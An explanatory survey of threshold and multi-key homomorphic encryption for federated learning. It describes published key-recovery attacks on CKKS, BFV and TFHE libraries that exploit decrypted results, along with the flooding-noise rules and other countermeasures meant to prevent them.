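The masks can't replace flooding noise because they cancel when the shares are added. They hide what an individual share reveals about an update, but the total still contains the ciphertext error, covered only by the small noise from the shares. In their simulation proof, Wu and colleagues argue that the shares look random because each contains fresh noise, but they don't use the flooding lemma to show that the total hides the ciphertext error. Nobody outside the team appears to have published an assessment of SMHE, so it is unknown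 whether this gap leads to an actual leak.

### A joint key instead of masks

xMK-CKKS prevents the CDKS leak without any masks. Ma and colleagues call it a multi-key scheme because they developed it from multi-key CKKS, but it has one joint public key and a secret key split among the participants. In the terms used here, that makes it a threshold scheme, and Wu and colleagues classify it as one too.

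The joint key b is the sum of the three hospitals' public keys. Each hospital encrypts as in CDKS, but with b in place of its own public key, so hospital A hides its update with the term u_A·b, where u_A is A's small random polynomial.

All the ciphertexts now belong to the same key, so the server needs no separate slots. It adds the first halves to get C0 and the second halves to get C1, then sends C1 to every hospital. A returns the share h_A = C1·s_A + e_A, and B and C do the same with their keys. The server then computes

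C0 + h_A + h_B + h_C ≈ Δ(m_A + m_B + m_C) (modulo q)

Because C1 mixes the randomness of all three hospitals, A's share does not cancel the term that hides A's update.

Joint decryption adds little communication. The server sends out half a ciphertext, and each participant returns a share of the same size. Ma and colleagues tested the scheme on ten Jetson Nano boards, small computers standing in for devices in a health-monitoring system. The boards trained a model with 492 weights to recognise falls from motion-sensor data. Each encrypted update took about 87 KB, and joint decryption added 43 KB in each direction.

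With 40 passes through the local data per round, the model converged in five rounds and reached 93.53 per cent accuracy, compared with 93.81 per cent without encryption. The boards drew 2.4 watts on average with either xMK-CKKS or the original multi-key CKKS, so closing the leak did not measurably increase energy use at this scale.

### The collusion claim for xMK-CKKS

Ma and colleagues claim that a server colluding with k of the N participants learns nothing about the others' individual updates as long as k < N − 1. At least two participants must therefore stay honest. The scheme would tolerate up to eight colluding hospitals out of ten, but only one out of three.

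Their argument considers two things the colluders might try. First, suppose everyone except A colludes, and they use their secret keys to remove as much as they can from A's fresh ciphertext. They are left with approximately

−u_A·a·s_A + Δm_A

plus small errors. This is still encrypted under A's own key, which they do not have. The colluders could also subtract their own updates from the decrypted sum, but this exposes an individual update only when a single participant remains honest. That is why the claim stops at N − 2 colluders.

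This argument is weaker than a simulation proof. Ma and colleagues show that two attempts fail, but neither attempt uses A's decryption share. Elsewhere they argue that fresh ciphertexts and shares each look random under the ring-learning-with-errors assumption. That does not show what an observer can learn from all of them together with the decrypted sum.

Ma and colleagues require the share noise to have a larger variance than the encryption errors but do not say how much larger, so an organisation has no specific noise level to implement. *Privacy-Enhanced Zero-Order Federated Learning via xMK-CKKS over Wireless Channels* (2026) still builds on the scheme. It uses encryption errors with a standard deviation of 3.2 and makes the variance of the share noise depend on those errors. Key recovery is a practical concern in this setting, since *Unveiling the insecurity of threshold FHE based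 federated learning* demonstrates such attacks by the server and by a single participant. Whether a particular xMK-CKKS system is vulnerable depends on its noise and on what the attacker sees.

### When a participant drops out

xMK-CKKS needs every participant in every round. Suppose hospital C's connection fails before C sends anything. A and B have encrypted under a joint key that includes C's public key, so the server cannot decrypt even the sum of their two updates without a share from C. The round is lost unless C returns. To continue without C, A and B need a new joint key and have to encrypt their updates again. A new hospital that wants to join causes the same problem.

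A system can avoid depending permanently on absent members by making a new joint key each round. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *An Efficient and Multi-Private Key Secure Aggregation Scheme for Federated Learning*, do this with a different cryptosystem. They first establish which participants are online, then combine those participants' keys. The drawback is that key setup becomes part of every round.

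SMHE does not need a joint key. If C is absent from the start, the server forms the ring from A and B, using the ciphertexts and masking items they have already sent. A new hospital can join just as easily, as in other multi-key schemes.

Wu and colleagues tested this with up to half of 50 participants excluded. After 10,000 rounds, the small network's accuracy was still above 85 per cent and the AlexNet's above 66 per cent. The version of xMK-CKKS used as the baseline needed at least 80 per cent of the participants to decrypt, and accuracy fell almost to random guessing when fewer remained. This version tolerates more missing participants than the scheme Ma and colleagues describe, in which a single missing share blocks decryption.

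The test covers participants whom the server leaves out before it combines the ciphertexts. A hospital that drops out after that point stops SMHE as well, because the combined ciphertext already contains the hospital's update and its neighbours' slots contain its masks. The server can complete the decryption only when it has a share from every hospital it included.

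## Threshold BFV and CKKS with too little noise: when decrypted results reveal the shared key

The masks in SMHE and the joint key in xMK-CKKS keep a server from reading a hospital's update out of that hospital's decryption share, but they don't hide the ciphertext error in the final result. Participants add flooding noise to hide that error. If they add too little, someone who collects decrypted results may be able to calculate the joint secret key, which nobody should ever hold.

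The weakness was first discovered in ordinary CKKS, where one party holds the whole key. Its designers had proved CKKS secure under IND-CPA, a test in which the attacker never sees a decryption. The same test did not reveal the leak in CDKS.

### The IND-CPA-D game

Li and Micciancio (2021), in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers*, proposed a stronger test called IND-CPA-D, which some papers write as CPAD. The D refers to decryption. The test is a game between an attacker and a challenger who holds the keys:

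1. The challenger creates the keys, gives the attacker the public ones and secretly picks "left" or "right".
2. The attacker submits pairs of messages. For each pair, the challenger returns an encryption of the left or the right message, always following its secret choice.
3. The attacker names computations to run on these ciphertexts. The challenger runs them honestly and returns the encrypted results.
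4. The attacker can have any of these ciphertexts decrypted, but only if the left messages and the right messages should give the same result.
5. The attacker guesses "left" or "right". The scheme is secure if no efficient attacker does noticeably better than chance.

Suppose the attacker submits the pairs (2, 3) and (5, 4) and asks for their sum. The first entries and the second entries both sum to 7, so the challenger decrypts the result. The attacker learns nothing new from an answer of exactly 7, but might learn something from 7.0000013, because the extra digits come from the ciphertext error, which depends on the secret key.

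The attacker in this game is semi-honest in that it cannot submit ciphertexts it has tampered with or made up. Li and Micciancio also proved that IND-CPA-D is equivalent to IND-CPA for any scheme that decrypts correctly except with negligible probability, because the attacker already knows what the result should be and a correct decryption gives it no new information. In 2024, researchers found that widely used schemes did not always meet this correctness condition.

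Joint training closely resembles this game. Hospital B can encrypt any message under the joint public key, sees the combined ciphertext, and receives the decrypted result without holding the whole key. *A Critical Look into Threshold Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) therefore treats the participants' joint decryption as the restricted decryption that the game allows. Unlike the attacker in the game, who knows every input, B knows only its own update. The definition deliberately covers this stronger attacker because an observer may know or influence some of the other data.

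### How CKKS results reveal the key

Decryption of a ciphertext (c0, c1) starts with the value

v = c0 + c1·s = Δm + e_ct (modulo q)

CKKS leaves the error e_ct in the decrypted result, so an observer who knows the expected result can subtract Δm to get the error, then solve linear equations for the key.

The observer can even do without the expected result, because the same equation can be written as

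c1·s = v − c0 (modulo q)

where only s is unknown. *HE-OFT* (2026), a design for joint fine-tuning under encryption, points out that Li and Micciancio's attack does not need the message. This matters for federated averaging, where no participant knows all the updates in the sum.

With polynomials of 8,192 coefficients, the equation is a system of 8,192 linear equations in 8,192 unknowns. Li and Micciancio show that a single decrypted ciphertext is enough to recover the key, with high probability, if the modulus q is a prime or a product of distinct primes. Other moduli may require several decrypted ciphertexts.

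In practice, a CKKS library returns a list of numbers decoded from v, with small floating-point rounding errors, rather than v itself. The observer has to recover v exactly from these numbers, and it was not obvious that this would work on real software.

Li and Micciancio tried the attack on the open-source libraries HEAAN, PALISADE, SEAL and HElib. They used polynomials with 65,536 coefficients and parameters that give well over 256 bits of security by standard estimates. Under encryption, they ran computations typical of machine learning, such as the variance of 32,768 numbers and approximations of the logistic and exponential functions. They ran each setting 100 times per library, and in most settings they recovered the key every time. Each run took between several seconds and a minute, mostly spent creating keys, encrypting and computing.

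The attack failed at extreme settings, where the encoded numbers were too large for floating-point arithmetic to preserve v exactly. Li and Micciancio argue that lattice methods could still recover the key in such cases, but they did not test this because the dimensions are too large for current lattice software. More accurate libraries were slightly easier to attack. PALISADE's extra decoding precision helped the attack, while a rounding error in a variant of HEAAN made more runs fail.

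Li and Micciancio describe hospitals that upload encrypted medical records to a cloud service under one public key. An investigator asks for a statistic that reveals nothing about individual patients, so the service approves the query and returns the decrypted answer. That answer may be enough to calculate the key and decrypt every hospital's records. OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, a statement from the developers of PALISADE, describes a case closer to joint training. Several data owners receive a model computed from their combined data, and one of them uses it to recover the key and decrypt the others' data.

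Li and Micciancio told the library developers about their attack in October 2020. Some developers only warned users against sharing decrypted results, while others changed the software. PALISADE began adding Gaussian noise at decryption before the attack became public, and Li and Micciancio confirmed that their attack no longer worked against the new versions of PALISADE and HElib. *Remark on the Security of CKKS Scheme in Practice* (Cheon, Hong and Kim, 2020) discusses which applications the attack affects and introduces an extension of the HEaaN library.

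### Decryption failures in exact schemes

Two teams showed that the rounding BFV uses to remove error can also leak information. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues (2024) did so in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes*. Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024) did too, and wrote that Li and Micciancio had been wrong to treat exact schemes as safe. BFV had seemed safe because of this rounding, and the PALISADE developers had told users that the library's exact schemes were unaffected.

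Rounding gives the right answer only while the error stays below a limit. Suppose a scheme encodes whole numbers as multiples of 1,000. The value 7,003 has an error of 3, which rounding removes to give 7. But computing on a ciphertext increases its error. If the error reaches 600, the value becomes 7,600, which rounds to 8. An observer who knows the answer should be 7 can tell that the error has passed 500.

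Each right or wrong answer therefore reveals a little about the hidden error. Checri and colleagues found that an attacker with enough of these answers can determine the errors in the original ciphertexts, then solve linear equations to find the key, as with CKKS. The attack uses only valid ciphertexts produced by permitted operations.

Li and Micciancio's proof about exact schemes still holds. It assumes that decryption fails with negligible probability, and the tested libraries allowed computations that broke this assumption.

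Checri and colleagues tested BFV, a similar integer scheme called BGV, and TFHE, which usually encrypts single bits or small numbers. The table lists some of their results, each a complete recovery of the secret key.

| Library and scheme | Estimated or nominal security | Fresh ciphertexts | Decryptions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL, BFV | 227 bits | 7,393 | 664,138 | 1 min 20 s |
| OpenFHE, BFV | 128 bits | 16,235 | 3,357,143 | 19 min 30 s |
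| OpenFHE, BFV | 256 bits | 32,700 | 6,630,736 | 75 min 30 s |
| Lattigo, BFV, one key | 106 bits | 9,814 | 1,071,497 | 6 min 40 s |
| Lattigo, BFV, five participants | 106 bits | 11,595 | 1,137,984 | 18 min 20 s |
| TFHElib, TFHE | 128 bits | 3,678 | 146,072 | 0.2 s |

Checri and colleagues report that the attack typically takes less than an hour on an average laptop, using a few thousand ciphertexts and up to about a million evaluations or decryptions. The OpenFHE runs needed more decryptions than that, and two of them took longer than an hour. A higher security rating did not prevent the attack, because the rating measures how hard it is to find the key without seeing any decryptions. It did not reliably slow the attack either. With SEAL, the attack broke BFV parameters rated at 227 bits in 1 min 20 s but took 2 min 50 s to break parameters rated at 95 bits. The 95-bit set had polynomials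 of the same size but a larger modulus, which lowers the rating and also increases the work the attack requires.

HElib was the only library tested that resisted the attack. It estimates the error in each ciphertext and refuses to decrypt when the error may be too large, so the attacker almost never sees a wrong answer. Checri and colleagues caution that an attacker might still narrow down the possible errors, which would weaken the encryption without breaking it.

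The other team reached similar results with different methods. According to a talk abstract in Université de Rennes' *Séminaire de Cryptographie*, the team's attacks recovered keys through the public interfaces of OpenFHE and TFHE-rs, another TFHE library. The talk also covered attacks on threshold schemes such as Noah's Ark.

### Why threshold schemes are especially exposed

When a single party holds the key, an application can keep decrypted results private. A threshold scheme gives decrypted results to several parties, so each of them already has the access an attacker needs. As Checri and colleagues explain, joint decryption is equivalent to ordinary decryption under the sum of the key shares. If ordinary decryption leaks that key, joint decryption leaks it to every participant. The same applies when any t of the N participants can decrypt.

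In BFV, whoever adds up the decryption shares also sees the value before rounding, so adding too little noise to the shares can expose the ciphertext error even if decryption never fails.

Mouchet and colleagues had required flooding noise in the security proof for their 2021 threshold scheme, but they left open which concrete attacks it would prevent. Checri and colleagues supplied one by testing Lattigo, the library based on that scheme. The outcome depended on the standard deviation of the noise that each participant added:

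- With no noise, which Lattigo allowed up to version 4, the attack worked without changes.
- With a standard deviation of 3.2, the default in version 5, it still recovered the key, as the five-participant row in the table records.
- With 2^30, a value suggested in the library's examples, a slower version remained practical. It had to examine about 50 times as many ciphertexts.
- With noise scaled to both the ciphertext error and the desired security level, the attack failed.

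Noise of 2^30 hides the error in a fresh ciphertext fairly well. But the error grows during computation while the noise stays the same size, so after enough computation the noise no longer hides it. Checri and colleagues tested the main step of this version of the attack on Lattigo. Among 600 ciphertexts, they correctly identified the 13 that had no error in the coefficient they were examining.

The noise rule in Mouchet and colleagues' proof avoids this by making the noise variance

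σ_smg² = 2^λ · σ_ct²

where σ_ct is the standard deviation of the ciphertext error at the time of decryption and λ is the security level in bits. For λ = 128, the noise has to be 2^64 times as wide as the error. Somebody also has to keep track of the error throughout the computation, since a value that was sufficient for one sum may be too small for a longer calculation.

CKKS has an additional problem because the noise stays in the result. Checri and colleagues conclude that existing threshold versions are either insecure or likely to lose their precision, and that the required noise would make results on 64-bit data unusable. A larger scale factor Δ can restore the precision but makes ciphertexts larger, so their conclusion depends on which parameters a system can support. Researchers still disagree about how much noise CKKS needs. DE-CKKS, a variant that OpenFHE supports, is also vulnerable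 to key recovery.

### Key recovery during federated learning

In the experiments above, the attacker chose what to encrypt, compute and decrypt. A training system doesn't give an attacker that much control, but Checri and colleagues point out that it can provide the same information. Suppose the server in a federated training project receives no decryption shares or decrypted results during training. If the participants later publish the finished model, the server can match the published weights with the encrypted weights it has stored.

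In *Unveiling the (in)Security of Threshold FHE-Based Federated Learning*, Bendoukha, Sirdey and colleagues (2025) extended the earlier attacks from the abstract game to federated learning. They showed that either the server or a single participant can recover the encryption key. They describe the threat as stealthy, with very limited effect on the progress of training or the quality of the final model, so participants cannot rely on a drop in accuracy to reveal an attack.

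This result applies more directly to hospitals than the library tests do, because it concerns the parties and messages of a training system. It also means that the collusion rules described earlier give less assurance. The hospitals may have chosen a threshold scheme so that the server would need help from all of them to decrypt an individual update, but here the server or one hospital can obtain the key without that help.

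### What the shared key opens

The leak in CDKS gives the server one participant's update each time it sees that participant's share. A threshold scheme's shared key exposes much more, because whoever has it can decrypt every participant's updates encrypted under the joint public key. This includes updates from old rounds, if the attacker kept the ciphertexts, and from future rounds until the participants replace the key.

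The attacker no longer needs anyone's decryption share, so the honest hospitals cannot stop the attacker by refusing to decrypt. If they notice after 50 rounds and start adding more noise, the attacker can still read the first 50 rounds and any new updates encrypted under the old key.

As with the leak in CDKS, the server can most easily use what it learns, because it has all the fresh ciphertexts. Hospital B would have to intercept them or find them in a public transcript. Once B has the key, the other hospitals are no better protected than if they had all held the same secret key from the start.

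### Countermeasures and their cost

Checri and colleagues recommend flooding noise for every threshold scheme and say that libraries must not make it optional. To measure the slowdown, they calculated parameters for BFV with five participants and a decryption failure rate of 2^−40, then timed 10,000 multiplications in OpenFHE. Each multiplication took between 1.12 and 4.3 times as long as with the library's usual parameters, depending on how many were performed in sequence. The largest increases came when the larger modulus also required polynomials with twice as many coefficients. The number of participants made little difference, at least up to a few tens.

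These timings do not apply directly to federated averaging, which does not need to multiply ciphertexts. There, the main drawbacks are the larger ciphertexts and, with CKKS, the loss of precision.

Two other countermeasures prevent decryption failures. A library can track the error and refuse to decrypt above a limit, as HElib does, provided that failures below the limit are also negligibly rare. At a depth of four multiplications, this increased the time for one BFV multiplication from 24.6 to 33.4 milliseconds. The system can instead reset the ciphertext error after every operation, a procedure called bootstrapping. For TFHE, reducing the failure probability from 2^−80 to 2^−128 raised the bootstrapping time from 40 to 60 milliseconds. In a talk at Crypto 2024, Checri and colleagues gave rough overheads of 35 per cent for blocking decryption, 45 per cent for flooding and 50 per cent for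 bootstrapping. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) also note that a negligible bootstrapping failure probability stops the 2024 attacks on exact schemes.

Preventing decryption failures is enough to protect the key when one party holds it and releases only rounded results. Joint decryption exposes the unrounded value even when no failures occur, so a threshold scheme still needs flooding noise.

Li and Micciancio discuss several ways to change the output of CKKS decryption. The most obvious is to add fresh Gaussian noise, but if someone can have the same ciphertext decrypted many times, averaging the answers removes most of the noise. Always adding the same noise for the same ciphertext can prevent this. The result can also be rounded so coarsely that the error no longer affects it. CKKS then behaves like an exact scheme, and the equivalence between IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D applies, as long as the rounding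 almost never fails. In a threshold scheme, the rounding would have to happen before anyone sees the combined value, which is not possible with ordinary decryption shares.

Participants can also replace their keys regularly, which limits the number of decryptions under one key and the damage if a key leaks. *MOSAIC-FL, a micro-service based privacy-preserving framework with application to genomics* (2026) combines flooding noise with a new collective key in every round. The new keys address a related attack that combines shares from different groups of decrypting participants, and the paper reports that they add negligible overhead compared with local training and communication. CKKS still needs the noise when keys are replaced, because one decryption without it may be enough to reveal the key.

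### Does real training provide enough decryptions?

The attacks on exact schemes used hundreds of thousands or millions of decryptions, and a real system may never perform that many. The earlier example model, with 2^20 weights, needs 128 ciphertexts per round, or 12,800 over a hundred rounds. The attack on Lattigo with five participants used about 90 times as many. But the AlexNet in Wu and colleagues' tests had 1.25 million weights and trained for about 10,000 rounds. At 8,192 weights per ciphertext, that would take about 1.5 million decryptions, more than the Lattigo attack used.

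Another objection is that the security game lets the attacker choose the computations, whereas federated averaging repeats the same short sum. Adding three fresh ciphertexts can at most triple the largest possible error, and sensible BFV parameters leave ample room for this. If the participants decrypt only the agreed sums, they should see no decryption failures to learn from.

According to a reply in the OpenFHE user forum thread *2024/116 and 2024/127 Attacks*, the attacks succeeded in the library tests because the computation went beyond what the parameters allowed for. OpenFHE already uses a worst-case estimate of the error from additions, but its settings are meant for additions that each bring in an independent ciphertext, while the attacks repeatedly add ciphertexts to themselves. After n doublings, the error is 2^n times its original size, so the user should have declared 2^n additions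 instead of n.

This explanation helps only if something enforces the limit, such as the proofs or public transcripts described earlier. Otherwise, a server that departs from the protocol can ask the participants to decrypt results that the parameters were not chosen to handle.

The objection is weaker for CKKS, which leaks even without failures. Noise that is too small may only delay key recovery until someone has collected enough decryptions to average it out. According to *HE-OFT*, about 500,000 repetitions would be enough in its own design, with noise eight times as large as in fresh encryption and ten participants decrypting. That is of the same order of magnitude as the number of queries the system is meant to answer.

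A limit on decryptions needs its own security analysis. Li and Micciancio define a version of IND-CPA-D in which the attacker gets at most k decryptions, and prove that for any fixed k of at least 2, some scheme is secure with k decryptions but completely insecure with k + 1. They constructed these schemes only for the proof, but the result shows that security for a given number of decryptions does not guarantee security for one more. They also constructed a scheme that is secure when the attacker fixes all its requests in advance but insecure when the attacker can choose a second request after seeing the first answer. Federated averaging resembles the second case, because each round's updates depend on the previous round's result.

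Morona-Mínguez and colleagues argue that the full definition is often too demanding, because covering every computation a scheme supports can require impractically large parameters. They think a relaxed version, application-aware IND-CPA-D, is better suited to federated learning. It defines security for a stated class of computations and a stated method of estimating the error, so a system that only averages updates can use parameters chosen for averaging. The guarantee does not hold if the participants decrypt the result of any other computation.

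## CKKS with flooding noise: how much is enough

Noise that protects the key can still be too small to protect the inputs. Passelègue and Stehlé (2024) gave an example in a talk on their paper *Low Communication Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption*. Someone encrypts either (10, 10) or (0, 0), multiplies the first number by 1 and the second by −1, and adds the products. Both pairs give 0, so the answer should not reveal which pair it came from. But the ciphertext error is larger for (10, 10).

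The difference comes from multiplication. In both BFV and CKKS, if two ciphertexts contain m0 and m1 with errors e0 and e1, their product has an error of about m0·e1 + m1·e0. Suppose the two inputs have errors e1 and e2, and the multipliers 1 and −1 are also encrypted, with errors f1 and f2. For (10, 10), the final error is about

(e1 − e2) + 10·(f1 + f2)

For (0, 0), the error is approximately e1 − e2. Anyone who sees the error, even with some noise added, has a better than even chance of telling the two cases apart.

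Passelègue and Stehlé compare several amounts of noise. If the noise is only slightly larger than the error, the observer can average it out over many decryptions. Moderate noise, which grows with the number of decryptions, makes averaging harder but still gives the observer a small advantage in telling (10, 10) from (0, 0). If the noise is at least 2^λ times as large as the error, where λ is the security level in bits, security can be proved by simulation.

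Federated averaging avoids this leak because it only adds ciphertexts. The error in a sum is the sum of the errors, whatever the messages are. The error still depends on the secret key, so the noise has to protect the key. Systems that train or fine-tune a model under encryption also multiply ciphertexts, so they need noise that protects both the key and the inputs.

### A noise rule from differential privacy

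After Li and Micciancio published their attack on CKKS, library developers added countermeasures, but nobody had proved that any of them met IND-CPA-D, the security definition in which the attacker sees decrypted results. *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (Li, Micciancio and colleagues, 2022) gave such a proof and a rule for how much noise to add.

In differential privacy, the publisher of statistics about a database adds enough noise to hide whether any one person's record is in it. Li and colleagues use noise in the same way to hide the difference between the exact result of a computation and the slightly inaccurate result that CKKS gives.

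Suppose the ciphertext error can shift a value by at most B, and the added noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The shifted and unshifted distributions then have a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how easily an observer can tell them apart, of at most

B² / (2σ²)

These divergences add up. For k decrypted ciphertexts with n values each, the total is at most k·n times as large. To reach a security level of κ bits, Li and colleagues set

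σ = 8 · √(k·n) · 2^(κ/2) · B

The encryption itself must have κ + 8 bits of security against an attacker who sees no decryptions. B must be a worst-case bound that anyone can calculate from the planned computation without the secret key.

For 128 bits, the factor 2^(κ/2) is 2^64, which Mouchet and colleagues also use for their threshold scheme. They multiply it by the standard deviation of the error, whereas Li and colleagues multiply it by the worst-case error, which is larger, and also account for the number of decryptions and the size of each ciphertext.

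They argue that the noise doesn't need to meet the full 128-bit standard. Encryption needs a wide margin because computers get faster and researchers find better algorithms. Neither helps an observer see through noise, because the two distributions themselves limit how well anyone can tell them apart. Li and colleagues therefore keep 128 bits for the encryption and choose a separate statistical level s for the noise, which gives

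σ = √(24·k·n) · 2^(s/2) · B

The table shows how many bits wider than B the noise must be for polynomials with 32,768 coefficients. Each extra bit doubles the width.

| Statistical level s | 1 decryption | 1,024 decryptions | 32,768 decryptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 73.8 bits | 78.8 bits | 81.3 bits |
| 80 | 49.8 bits | 54.8 bits | 57.3 bits |
| 64 | 41.8 bits | 46.8 bits | 49.3 bits |
| 32 | 25.8 bits | 30.8 bits | 33.3 bits |

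Li and colleagues define the level by the square of the observer's advantage, so 64 bits is weaker than it sounds. An observer who always guesses between two possibilities can be right with probability up to 1/2 + 2^−33, which is still very close to chance. Participants can replace their keys to allow more decryptions, but each new key gives an attacker another attempt, so Li and colleagues recommend a higher s for systems that change keys often.

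### Noise over many rounds

Under the rule, the noise grows with the square root of the number of decryptions. The three hospitals' hundred rounds of training take 12,800 decryptions of ciphertexts with 8,192 coefficients. At s = 64, the rule requires noise 47.6 bits wider than the error bound. The AlexNet in Wu and colleagues' tests would need about 1.5 million decryptions, more than a hundred times as many, but the noise would be only 3.4 bits wider.

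Li and colleagues add the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the individual decryptions and convert the total to a statistical distance once, at the end. A simpler analysis would calculate a statistical distance for each decryption and add those, but it would require more noise, which would have to grow in direct proportion to the number of decryptions.

In August 2026, Lee, Cojocaru and colleagues published a computer-checked proof of this step in *Verified Pythagorean Composition for Adaptive Cryptographic Games*. They wrote the proof themselves and used Rocq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. If γ is the ratio of the noise's standard deviation to the error bound, the decryptions raise an attacker's probability of success by at most

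√(k·n) / (2γ)

Adding the distances one by one would give k·√n / (2γ). For the three hospitals, the better bound allows noise narrower by a factor of about 113, or nearly 7 bits. For the AlexNet, the noise can be narrower by about 10 bits.

The new proof makes the rule that Li and colleagues gave in 2022 more trustworthy, particularly by covering attackers who choose each request after seeing the earlier answers. That matters in federated averaging, where each round's result affects the next round's updates. The proof does not reduce the noise in the rule, which already used the square root.

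The checked theorem assumes that the error never exceeds its bound. Lee and colleagues have not yet proved in Rocq that CKKS satisfies this assumption and their others. They do not recommend specific parameters, and they mention threshold schemes, where several parties release decryption shares, as a possible next application.

### The cost in precision

In CKKS, wider noise means fewer accurate digits. Li and colleagues consider software that handles numbers of up to 64 bits. If an application needs 32 accurate bits, as many machine-learning applications do, the ciphertext error and the noise must fit in the other 32. They estimate that this limits s to about 32, which they consider too low for most uses.

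They see two ways to get a higher level. One is to train with only 8 or 16 bits of precision, which is enough for some models and leaves room for an s of about 80 or 64. The other is to use a library that supports 128-bit numbers. This leaves about 96 bits to spare even when the application needs 32, which allows an s of about 128.

The worst-case error bound also increases the amount of noise needed. Under Mouchet and colleagues' formula, a fresh threshold ciphertext for three participants has an error of up to nearly 2^20, so a sum of three such ciphertexts has an error of up to about 2^21.4. Noise 47.6 bits wider than this has a standard deviation of about 2^69. Each hospital must add this much on its own, so the combined noise has a standard deviation √3 times as large, or 0.8 bits wider.

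To keep the answer accurate to about one part in a million, the scale factor Δ would have to be about 2^90. The earlier example, with noise of up to 2^50, needed a Δ of only about 2^72. Participants can still average updates with the larger Δ, but they need a larger modulus, and therefore larger ciphertexts or more of them.

### Can less noise be enough?

Li and colleagues also proved that IND-CPA-D security at κ bits requires at least about κ/4 bits of extra noise, while their own rule adds about κ/2. Their proof uses a test much like the (10, 10) example, in which two sets of encrypted inputs give the same result but different errors.

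These bounds are close in theory, because both grow exponentially with the security level, but the gap is wide in practice. The lower bound also contains a term that reduces it for larger polynomials. At 128 bits of security and with 8,192 coefficients, it is only about 12 bits, ignoring constant factors, while the rule requires about 73 bits for a single decryption. The proofs do not show whether noise between these two amounts would be safe.

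The 2022 analysis covers CKKS with a single key, where the attacker sees only final results. In 2025, Kluczniak and Santato extended it to shared decryption in *On Circuit Private, Multikey and Threshold Approximate Homomorphic Encryption*. In their multi-key test, the attacker holds the secret keys of all but one participant and sees everyone's decryption shares. The attacker must work out which of two sets of inputs, both giving the same result, the participants encrypted.

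Kluczniak and Santato prove that Gaussian noise is enough if it grows exponentially with the security level, and that significantly smaller noise lets an efficient attacker win. They worry that the vague advice on noise in Chen and colleagues' description of multi-key CKKS leads developers to choose parameters that are too optimistic.

Their secure version of multi-key CKKS also changes how the ciphertexts are combined. Whoever does the computation adds a fresh encryption of zero under each participant's key, then adds wide noise to the first position of the combined ciphertext but not to the participants' own slots. Each participant also adds noise to its decryption share. In the security test, an honest party combines the ciphertexts and keeps its random values secret, so the test doesn't cover a server that generates these values itself and later uses them to analyse the shares. Passelègue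 and Stehlé point out more generally that, in threshold schemes, randomness added by a server cannot protect anyone from that server.

According to Passelègue and Stehlé, the attack behind the 2025 lower bound relies on multiplication making the error depend on the inputs. They note that BFV has the same property, so similar lower bounds apply to threshold BFV. But the attack does not work on a system that only adds fresh ciphertexts, so the lower bound does not rule out using less noise in such a system.

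### When the error estimate is too low

How well flooding noise protects the secret key depends on the error estimate used to set the amount of noise. Library developers often use an estimate of the typical error instead of the worst case, because it is much smaller and allows less noise. *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on this approach that recovered the secret key from OpenFHE, the successor to PALISADE, after a single decryption.

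OpenFHE was the first major open-source library whose developers said they had implemented the noise rule from 2022. It runs a computation once with new keys and sample data to estimate the error, then again with the real data, adding noise scaled to that estimate. Guo and colleagues found that the estimate can be far too low when the inputs are related.

Adding a million ciphertexts with independent errors typically increases the error by a factor of a thousand, the square root of a million, because the errors partly cancel. Adding a million copies of the same ciphertext increases the error by a factor of a million, because identical errors don't cancel. OpenFHE's estimate used the square root in both cases. With enough copies, the error becomes so much larger than the added noise that an observer can determine the error exactly.

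Guo and colleagues tested this with polynomials of 16,384 coefficients and a statistical level of 30 bits, the minimum in OpenFHE. With 2^57 copies, which take only 57 doublings to produce, the attack succeeded in all 100 runs and took a little over a minute. A higher statistical level would not have helped much, because the attacker needs just one more doubling for each extra bit.

Like the attacks on exact schemes, this one requires the attacker to influence the computation, a condition that would not be met if the hospitals decrypted only the agreed sums. Guo and colleagues recommend worst-case estimates whenever someone without the key sees the results.

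Guo and colleagues also tested a defence used in HElib, which always adds the same noise to the same ciphertext so that nobody can average it out. They found a way around it and concluded that it adds no protection.

### Noise measured at decryption

Another way to avoid a pessimistic bound is to measure the actual error during decryption. Yuriy Polyakov proposed a method called dynamic error estimation to do this, and the PALISADE developers implemented it. Li and colleagues named the resulting scheme DE-CKKS.

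CKKS can encode complex numbers. If an application uses only real numbers, every imaginary part should be zero, so any nonzero imaginary part after decryption must be error. The spread of these values shows how large the error in the real parts is likely to be. DE-CKKS measures this spread, σ_e, and adds noise with a standard deviation of √(k + 1)·σ_e, where k is the number of decryptions allowed. In the PALISADE developers' tests with 8,192 coefficients, the estimate was within two bits of the true error.

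Estimating the error accurately causes a new leak. The error can depend on the inputs, so the amount of noise now depends on them too, and an observer can see how noisy a result is. Li and colleagues tested this in PALISADE with the formula x² − y. They used either x = 0 and y = 0, or x = 100 and y = 10,000, so the exact answer was 0 each time. Over 100 runs with 1,024 values per ciphertext, the largest deviation from zero averaged 0.00000011 for the first pair and 0.0000187 for the second, about 175 times as much.

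This broke IND-CPA-D security, but Li and colleagues did not see how to use it to recover the key. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) present an attack on DE-CKKS in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes* that does so, recovering the full key in hours on an average laptop. They reported the weakness through responsible disclosure, and their abstract, last revised in May 2026, still describes DE-CKKS as supported in OpenFHE.

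The attack is an instance of a more general result. The basic versions of BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE add two encrypted messages by adding their ciphertexts. Checri and colleagues prove that no scheme with this property can be IND-CPA-D secure if it allows additions that are not immediately followed by bootstrapping, which resets the error. They also show that, in such a scheme, any attack that requires decrypting ciphertexts the attacker made can be converted into one that uses only the decryptions IND-CPA-D allows.

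This can be reconciled with the 2022 proof that CKKS with enough noise is secure, because the proof covers only computations whose error stays within a bound that anyone can calculate in advance. The noise required grows with that bound. A system that relies on the proof therefore has to track the bound through every addition and reject any computation that its parameters cannot support.

### Smaller noise for a fixed computation

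The attacks on OpenFHE and DE-CKKS succeed because the attacker can choose an unusual computation or unusual inputs. A group that only averages updates could rule these out and set the noise for the one computation it performs. This is the idea behind application-aware security, which Morona-Mínguez and colleagues favour for federated learning.

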